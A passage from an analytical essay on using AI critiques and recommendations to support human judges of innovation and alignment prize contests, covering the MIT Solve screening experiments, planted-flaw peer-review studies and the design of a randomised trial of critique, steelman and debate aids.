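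## AI advice to screeners of an innovation contest

AAAI's AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but left the verdict to people. MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs contests for technology with a social purpose, has tested AI advice that includes a verdict. In the first round of its contests, staff screen the entries and reject about half before outside judges read the rest. Two people normally screen each entry independently. By 2024, when more than 2,200 applicants entered, this was more work than the staff could manage.

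### Verdicts with and without reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describe a field experiment with 48 entries, which they picked at random from the 531 in MIT Solve's 2024 contest on fairer access to health care. Screeners had to pass or reject each entry on five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has at least reached the prototype stage.
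3. It addresses the contest's question.
4. It relies on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's screeners regard the first and fifth criteria as subjective and the other three as objective. The fifth is the closest to a prize panel's task. *Paid to Stop* is complete and answers its contest's question, so its result would depend almost entirely on this kind of judgment.

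GPT-4 assessed each entry against one criterion at a time, using past decisions as examples. It gave a percentage for how likely the entry was to meet the criterion, along with about 200 words of reasons. Lane and colleagues set the passing threshold at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and the AI recommended 20 of the 48. The threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, made the AI stricter than the people it was advising.

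Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates) and the other 156 were mostly business undergraduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order and on randomly chosen entries. The conditions were no recommendation, the AI's verdict on each criterion, and those verdicts with written reasons. About 21 people judged each entry in each condition. Everyone could read the full entry and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without recommendations involved some AI help.

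The table shows how often the screeners' verdicts matched the AI's. In the first column, the screeners had not seen the AI's verdict, so it could not have influenced theirs.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejection on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| AI recommended rejection on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
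| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Share of entries that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds. Without advice, 76% of screeners passed these entries. A recommendation alone turned about a quarter of those passes into rejections, and a recommendation with reasons turned about two-fifths. When the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds, both kinds of advice reversed about half of the passes, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Adding reasons therefore made subjective rejections almost as influential as objective ones.

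Unaided screeners passed more entries than MIT Solve wanted, so the lower pass rates could be an improvement, but only if the screeners rejected the right entries. In interviews, screeners said they often gave an entry the benefit of the doubt when they had no clear reason to reject it.

### Experts and time

The advice affected experts and non-experts similarly, except that when the AI recommended passing an entry, its reasons mainly influenced the non-experts. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the advice more critically, looking for evidence for or against it, but usually ended up agreeing with it.

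Doctors seem to have done better in a study of skin-cancer diagnosis. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Lane and colleagues' experts may have done worse than the clinicians because they were counted as experts for their connection with MIT Solve. They know the contest well but may know little about a particular health technology. Alignment researchers on a prize panel would have more specialised knowledge, but it would help them mostly with objections they can check, like the one about the cable.

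The advice did not save time, as screeners took about equally long in all three conditions. However, each entry had a timer counting down from two and a half minutes to even out the time people spent, so the experiment was a poor test of whether advice makes screening faster. Boussioux nevertheless said in the interview that the advice had not made it faster. Two and a half minutes is also very little time to check 200 words of reasons against an application, and a panel with half an hour per entry might defer to the advice less.

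### Checking or deferring

Screeners may follow advice more often because the reasons given for it are good, not because they are deferring to it. If so, those who read the reasons should have made better decisions than those who saw only the verdict. No version of the paper found this improvement, though the versions disagree about parts of the comparison, which also included a group without AI advice. In the first version, screeners who saw only the verdict chose entries that outside judges rated more highly than those chosen by either of the other groups. According to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI advice did better than the group without it, and reasons added nothing. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which verdicts alone improved decisions and verdicts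 with reasons did not.

In that later version, the reasons also substantially increased false rejections, meaning rejections of entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. The 2025 version raises the possibility that these entries include unconventional ones with high potential. All these comparisons depend on only 48 entries and on experts' opinions of them, which are unreliable. Still, the reasons increased agreement without improving decisions, which suggests that screeners deferred to the AI more than they were persuaded by good arguments.

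Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely screeners examined an entry. When the AI gave reasons for an objective rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When the AI gave no reasons for a subjective rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners without reasons were searching for whatever the AI had disliked, while those given reasons could rely on them. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

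In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding about. People welcomed the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the AI's advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions substantially more accurate.

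*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found more benefit from explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overruled wrong advice no more often with an explanation (37.7% of the time) than without one (40.0%). Judges on a prize panel need to overrule the AI when it is wrong about an entry.

Deference to the AI matters less if the AI judges better than the people it advises, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a test in which AI models and people predicted which of two Kickstarter projects would raise more money. All 30 projects launched after the models' training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered nearly four in five pairs correctly, while the best human forecasters managed about three in five. Combined human and AI predictions were less accurate than the AI's alone.

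A panel in that position should probably defer to the model. But Kickstarter projects have a measurable result, which made it possible to know the model was good. Alignment proposals have no comparable result, and in TASTE, which measured agreement with AI safety researchers, the best model agreed with them less than other researchers did.

### A verdict or an objection

If an AI recommends rejecting *Paid to Stop*, the judge can copy that verdict without doing any work, but to check it she would have to assess the whole entry. Adding that the idea is "not developed enough to merit a reviewer's time" hardly helps, because this only restates the verdict. When a critique gives no verdict, as with the cable objection, she has a narrower claim to check and decides for herself what it means for the entry.

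A critique differs less from a recommendation when the judge doesn't check it, because a list of faults reads like a case for rejection even if it doesn't include a recommendation. A critic that is free to approve entries also comes close to recommending an entry whenever it reports no serious flaw. Either kind of advice may anchor a panel if all its members read it.

In MIT Solve's experiment, the reasons always appeared with a verdict, so it can't show whether screeners would have deferred as much to the reasons alone, and it is only indirect evidence about critiques. The most relevant result for a panel is that fluent text about a matter of opinion changed people's decisions without improving them.

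Lane and colleagues recommend using AI as a "sounding board" that evaluators can question. Several screeners wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, but the researchers warn that this could take more time and effort. The researchers also propose showing reasons for accepting an entry beside reasons for rejecting it, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on Okoone's company blog about the later version. For a prize panel, that would mean showing the strongest case for an entry and a critique of it, with no recommendation.

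### A tool that decided the clear cases

In 2025, MIT Solve began using AI in its actual screening, but in a different role. The new tool estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted it into "pass", "fail" or "to review". Staff decided only on the "to review" group. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the tool halved the time needed to screen that year's more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours by hand.

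That saves about 95 hours, or two minutes per application. The saving came from giving people fewer entries to decide, whereas in the experiment people still judged every entry and saved no time. Entries with long arguments would take more than four minutes each to screen, so the possible saving is larger, but it is also harder to decide which cases are clear.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the organisation checked the results, but doesn't give the share of applications in each of the three groups. Staff rejected most of the "to review" applications, from 59% in the economic prosperity contest to 73% in health. Only 3% of the group reached the semi-finals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve therefore considers letting the tool reject more applications automatically. But in a group of 1,000 applications, 3% would be 30 semi-finalists, so a higher cut-off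 would need to remove the many weak entries without rejecting the few strong ones.

MIT Solve also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed without human help. People agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that people would have failed, which gives later judges more to read but doesn't eliminate anyone. The tool had failed the other two. On a second look, reviewers decided that it had been right to fail one and that the other should have passed, though it would not have reached the semi-finals.

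One false rejection is encouraging, but the audit was small. At least eight of the 80 applications were passes, so it covered at most 72 rejections. One mistake in 72 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7.5%. Anyone repeating the audit should also not know the tool's verdicts, because merely seeing a verdict raised agreement from 54% to 73% in the earlier experiment.

The tool was much worse at giving reasons than at giving verdicts. In 53% of the cases where it and the staff both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the reasons it selected was wrong. They found 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve is not yet ready to send them. Saunders and colleagues' summary critic had a similar gap. A tool like this might write poor critiques of entries even if it helps a panel decide which ones to read first.

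### Tests on past applications in Spain and Estonia

Public funders have less freedom to experiment than private contests. Spain's innovation agency, CDTI, wanted help judging the social impact of young technology companies applying to its Neotec grant programme. It could not legally randomise real funding decisions, so it waited until the 2025 decisions were final and had people assess the applications again. Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls this a shadow experiment.

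One AI model scored each proposal for social impact, and another, Google's Gemini, wrote a justification. CDTI's technical staff, volunteers from elsewhere in the agency, and outside experts on social impact took part, and all three groups found future impact very hard to predict. The AI's information led to small but consistent improvements, though Apolitical gives no figures. The result is more favourable to written justifications than MIT Solve's, but the scores alone may have caused the improvements.

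A prize panel could copy this design with last year's entries, at no risk to any entrant. But its judges would know that their decisions had no consequences, so they might check the AI's advice more or less carefully than in a real contest.

In November 2026, the University of Tartu objected to the Estonian Research Council's plan to test AI in evaluating grant applications, even though the test would have no consequences. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, the university's vice rector for research, wrote that the council had not explained what the AI would do, how its work would relate to expert review, or how anyone would judge whether the test had succeeded. She also asked who would process unpublished research ideas, and with what safeguards.

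Her other objections were about the effects of using such a system. Human experts have to declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations, but an applicant may have no meaningful way to challenge a decision that an AI influenced. The AI might treat unconventional ideas or some fields unfairly, and researchers might start writing for the algorithm. Moora said she did not oppose using AI, and noted that it could also increase the number of applications faster than experts can review them.

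The council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, replied that this was a trial run on projects that human experts had already evaluated. The lead researchers had asked their teams for objections and received none, and the AI models ran in closed environments. She said the experiment was meant to investigate risks such as bias against original ideas before the council considered using AI in real decisions. She expected the first conclusions before Christmas.

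Tõnnisson's reply addresses the immediate risk to applicants, but the comparison she describes may not detect bias against original ideas. If the human experts undervalued an unusual project, an AI that undervalues it too will appear accurate. The comparison also can't show how experts would change their scores after reading the AI's assessments, because the human and AI assessments are made separately. To learn that, the council would have to show the AI's assessments to some reviewers and withhold them from others.

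## Panel hours, and a trial that would show whether standards hold

An AI critique may improve a judge's verdict, but the judge has to spend time checking it. Suppose that a judge needs *r* minutes to judge an entry unaided, that critiques save a share *s* of that time, and that she sees *c* critiques and needs *v* minutes to check each one. The time per judgment is then

*r*(1 − *s*) + *cv*,

so critiques save time only if *s* is greater than *cv*/*r*.

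### When critiques save time

Checking three critiques takes 15 minutes at five minutes each, the low end of what Cooper and colleagues' raters needed for a short critique. TASTE's researchers had only ten minutes for a whole proposal, so three critiques can't save time on such a short entry, even if the judge never reads the entry itself. On an entry that takes 60 minutes, they save time only if *s* is above 25%. That threshold rises to 75% if each critique takes 15 minutes to check, and falls to about 8% for a single five-minute critique.

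Nobody has measured *s* for a prize panel. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people took about as long to evaluate summaries with critiques as without them, so any time they saved roughly equalled the time they spent on the critiques. A large *s* would not necessarily be good, because judges can save nearly all of *r* by not reading the work they are judging. Two of the four people who rated a paper from ChatGPT's critique never opened the paper.

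A panel also has to limit *c*, because the critics that find the most flaws tend to make the most comments. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. At five minutes per comment, a judge would need more than four hours to check one paper's comments. If a panel has time for three critiques, it should probably get them from different models, because all of Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, whereas running the same model three times found no new ones.

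### An illustrative contest with 200 entries

All the numbers in this example are invented. A contest receives 200 entries, and each takes a judge 60 minutes. If four judges read every entry, the panel needs 800 hours. If one judge reads every entry and three more read only the quarter that pass, it needs

200 + 50 × 3 = 350 hours.

If each entry has three critiques and they save judges no time, each judgment takes 75 minutes instead of 60, and the total is 437.5 hours. All of the saving therefore comes from the two stages, much as MIT Solve's sorting tool saved time by leaving people fewer entries to decide. The critiques add 87.5 hours, which is justified only if they prevent wrong decisions.

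To estimate how many wrong decisions could be prevented, suppose that 20 of the 200 entries are sound and that each judge independently accepts 70% of the sound entries and 20% of the flawed ones. The first judge passes 14 sound entries and 36 flawed ones, which makes the 50 above. If an entry wins when at least two of the three later judges accept it, about 11 sound entries and 4 flawed ones win.

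If four judges read every entry and three votes were needed to win, they would choose about 13 sound entries and 5 flawed ones. The two-stage panel loses only the entries that the first judge rejects and the other three would all have accepted. On these assumptions, it saves 450 hours and loses two sound entries.

The panel has to spend more hours if the first judge wrongly rejects sound work more often. Only this rate of false rejection changes in the table.

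| First judge's false rejections | Sound entries lost at the first stage | Sound winners, two stages | Sound winners, four judges on every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| 30% | 6 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

A rate of 50% is plausible. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 166 papers, each aiming to accept 23%. According to *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* in Communications of the ACM, each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment, each committee also rejected more than half of the papers the other had chosen as spotlights (13 of 25 and 13 of 23; NeurIPS 2021). Nobody knows which committee was right, so these disagreements aren't proven errors. But a single judge is unlikely to be more consistent than a committee.

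The contest would gain about three sound winners if critiques reduced the first judge's false rejection rate from 30% to 10%, and lose about three if they raised it to 50%. That loss is a real danger because nobody reviews a rejection at this stage. The panel could keep critiques for the second stage, where they would take 37.5 hours and at least two other judges would read the same entry.

The panel could instead spend the 87.5 hours on second readings. In that time, a new judge could reread about 53 of the 150 rejected entries, and three judges could then read each one that passes. On the same assumptions, this would add about one sound winner and one flawed one. Critiques at both stages would have to do better than that to be worth the hours. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, second readings would recover fewer sound entries.

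### Planted flaws that reviewers missed

The example assumes that an unaided judge catches 80% of flawed entries, but experiments with planted flaws suggest that this is optimistic.

Richard Smith, a former editor of the British Medical Journal, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers. HowStuffWorks reports that the 221 who replied found a median of two errors, that 16% found none, and that nobody found more than five. One reviewer later explained his low count in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. He reached the right verdict without finding most of the errors, so a trial that measures verdicts should plant only one flaw per entry.

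A later experiment did this at a leading AI conference. Nihar Shah and colleagues wrote three versions of a paper, each with one major error in a key claim, and collected 79 reviews through the conference's normal process. Makkuni (2025) reports in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's account of a talk by Shah, that 54 reviewers didn't comment on the section with the error, 19 thought it sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy." These figures add up to only 74. Makkuni also applies them to the version with the most obvious error, while Shah's slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) give 79 as the total number of reviews. The exact detection rate is therefore uncertain, but very few reviewers questioned the error. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, found another only sometimes and after a hint,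 and never found the third.

Prize entries often propose work nobody has done yet, so they resemble grant proposals more than finished papers. Thorne, James and colleagues (*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, 2026) took six real proposals to a British research council and weakened them in 42 ways, for example by removing key staff or compressing the timetable. All the reviewers were AI systems built on one small open model, so the experiment can't show what human judges would have caught. The systems detected 21.2% of the changes. A system that read one group of sections at a time did best, while one that imitated a panel of five experts did no better than a single reading.

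Detection also depended heavily on the type of change. The systems scored 0.41 out of 1 on mismatches between a proposal and its funding call, but 0.06 on losses of clarity, such as unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the models inferred what the unclear text meant instead of objecting to it. They also say that some of their changes were stress tests rather than plausible mistakes. A judge may be right to ignore an unexplained acronym, since it is a weak reason to reject a proposal. Before a trial, a few experts who know where each flaw is should confirm that it is serious enough to justify rejecting the proposal.

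AI models easily found Litvak's first set of errors, so he had to make them harder to find, partly by deleting text. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Alignment proposals can also fail by omission. *Paid to Stop*, for example, offers no reward for a working button. A trial that planted only false statements would miss such flaws and probably make critics look better than they are.

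Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 subtle, clear and blatant errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also included an unaltered copy of each paper to check whether the systems' other comments were correct, which Litvak did not do. The highest detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics, for a system the researchers had built, and 81.1% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in unaltered copies were false alarms. However, three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so a trial with one critic model provides little evidence about another.

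Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions of novelty and importance, and many of the errors in their study were in equations, numbers or citations. Results are worse for logical errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one error that altered a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer found 27% of the errors. Some of the missed errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in its final review.

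### Scores that change without any aid

Planted flaws test whether judges notice a particular mistake. A panel's general strictness can also change during a contest or between contests, even if the procedure stays the same.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The human-written idea was the same both times, though the participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so the change could be chance.

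Individual scores moved much more than the average. The reliability of a repeated score was 0.59, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice. From the size of the typical error, 1.585 points, Zhang and colleagues calculate how far one person's score has to move before the change is unlikely to be noise:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

If a judge lowers an entry's score from 7 to 4 after reading a critique, the critique may have caused the change, but judges sometimes change a score that much without reading one.

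Drift in judges' standards can also make a useless aid look effective. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in the researchers' standards. Prize organizers who introduce critiques this year and compare the scores with last year's could likewise mistake drift for improvement. They need to have judges score with and without critiques in the same weeks, and to give judges a few entries a second time without telling them.

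### Five ways to judge the same entry

A trial of AI aids could use entries of about 500 words, the length AI Alignment Awards asked for. Each judge reads an entry for ten minutes and records a score, a verdict and any serious flaw she has found. She then has ten more minutes with whatever the trial gives her group, and answers again.

| Arm | What the judge reads in the second ten minutes | What it is for |
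|---|---|---|
| Entry alone | The entry again | Measures what extra time achieves without an aid |
| Critique | One objection | Tests a case against the entry |
| Steelman | The strongest honest case for the entry | Tests a case in its favour |
| Both | A critique and a steelman, without replies | Tests whether each offsets the other's bias |
| Debate | The same two cases, shortened to make room for replies | Compared with "both", shows what rebuttal adds |

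Equal time matters because an aid has to help more than careful rereading does. The judge in the first arm can also revise her scores, so the effect of a critique is the change in the critique arm minus the change in the first arm. If scores for flawed entries fall by 0.8 points with a critique and rise by 0.4 without one, the effect is a fall of 1.2 points.

Recording a first score lets the organisers see what the aid changed, but it might also make the judge reluctant to change her answer. People often complain that reviewers revise their scores too little after authors reply. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) designed a randomised trial to investigate this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. The organisers can check for this reluctance by letting some judges in each arm skip the first score.

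The "both" and debate arms should have the same word limit, because a longer debate could impress judges without telling them anything more. Shah's slides report that when Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded reviews with useless text in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, people rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

Each entry with a planted flaw should have a sound twin, and no judge should see both. The twin of *Paid to Stop* could change only the last sentence, concluding just that the system has no reason to prevent a press and admitting that it has no reason to protect the button either. If judges reject the original more often than the twin, only the last sentence can explain the difference. Judges should decide on each entry as submitted, so that a defender can't repair a flawed one during the debate.

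### What to count

The trial needs to measure how many planted flaws judges find, how many sound entries they reject, and how often their verdicts match those of a group that has deliberated for much longer.

A judge finds a flaw when she states it and rejects the entry because of it. Somebody who doesn't know her arm should make that decision. In the critique arm, the share of flaws found depends on the critic as well as the judge. Let *h* be the share of flaws that the critic names, *a* the share of those that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of the remaining flaws that she finds by herself. The total is

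*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

Suppose that unaided judges find 60% of flaws. With a critic that names 70% of flaws (*h* = 0.7), judges find 90% of those it names (*a* = 0.9) and 40% of those it misses (*b* = 0.4), for a total of 75%. The total rises even though judges have become worse at finding the flaws the critic misses, perhaps because they stop looking. If the critic named only 27% of flaws, like the best reviewer in *ProReviewer*, the total would be about 54%, and the panel would do better without the critic. The organisers should therefore report *h*, *a* and *b* separately.

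Sound entries are harder to prepare than flawed ones, because an entry may contain a mistake that nobody planted. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of AI models, with other checks for calculations, to classify each complaint about an unaltered paper as a false alarm, a real problem or unclear. The deliberating group could do this for conceptual entries. It should also judge some real entries from past contests, since planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Its members should not see the aids or the judges' scores, so that the comparison is fair.

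### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose an aid raises the share of flaws found from *p*₁ = 60% to *p*₂ = 75%, and let *p* be the average of the two, 67.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

(1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 152

independent judgments of flawed entries. By the same formula, detecting a rise in false rejections from 30% to 45% takes about 163 judgments of sound entries. At 20 minutes each, the 315 judgments come to 105 hours per arm, or 525 hours for all five. That is half as much again as the 350 hours of judging in the illustrative contest.

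The arm would really need more than 152 judgments, because judgments by the same person are not independent. If each judge reads ten flawed entries and her results have a correlation of 0.1, the arm needs 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 289. Testing four aids also raises the risk that at least one will appear to work by chance. A stricter significance level of 1.25% for each comparison would correct for that, but it raises the 152 to about 216 before allowing for repeated judges.

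Running the trial inside a real contest might avoid the expense, but a contest with 200 entries would be too small. If its organisers added 20 flawed entries, they would get only 20 first-stage judgments of planted flaws, so even a comparison of two arms would take about 15 such contests. A review by Boudreau, revised in January 2026, brings together randomised experiments from journals, conferences and funding agencies. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, which had 11,603 submissions, researchers randomly chose which reviewers would receive private AI feedback on their reviews. According to the slides from NeurIPS, 27% of those who received it updated their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than among the others, but acceptance rates did not change significantly.

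A separate trial comparing judgments of the entry alone with judgments of the entry plus one critique would need 210 hours, before any allowance for repeated judges. It could use entries from a finished contest along with the planted ones, and several prizes could share the cost. The steelman would be the natural arm to add next, because the panel in the example makes more errors by rejecting sound entries than by accepting flawed ones.
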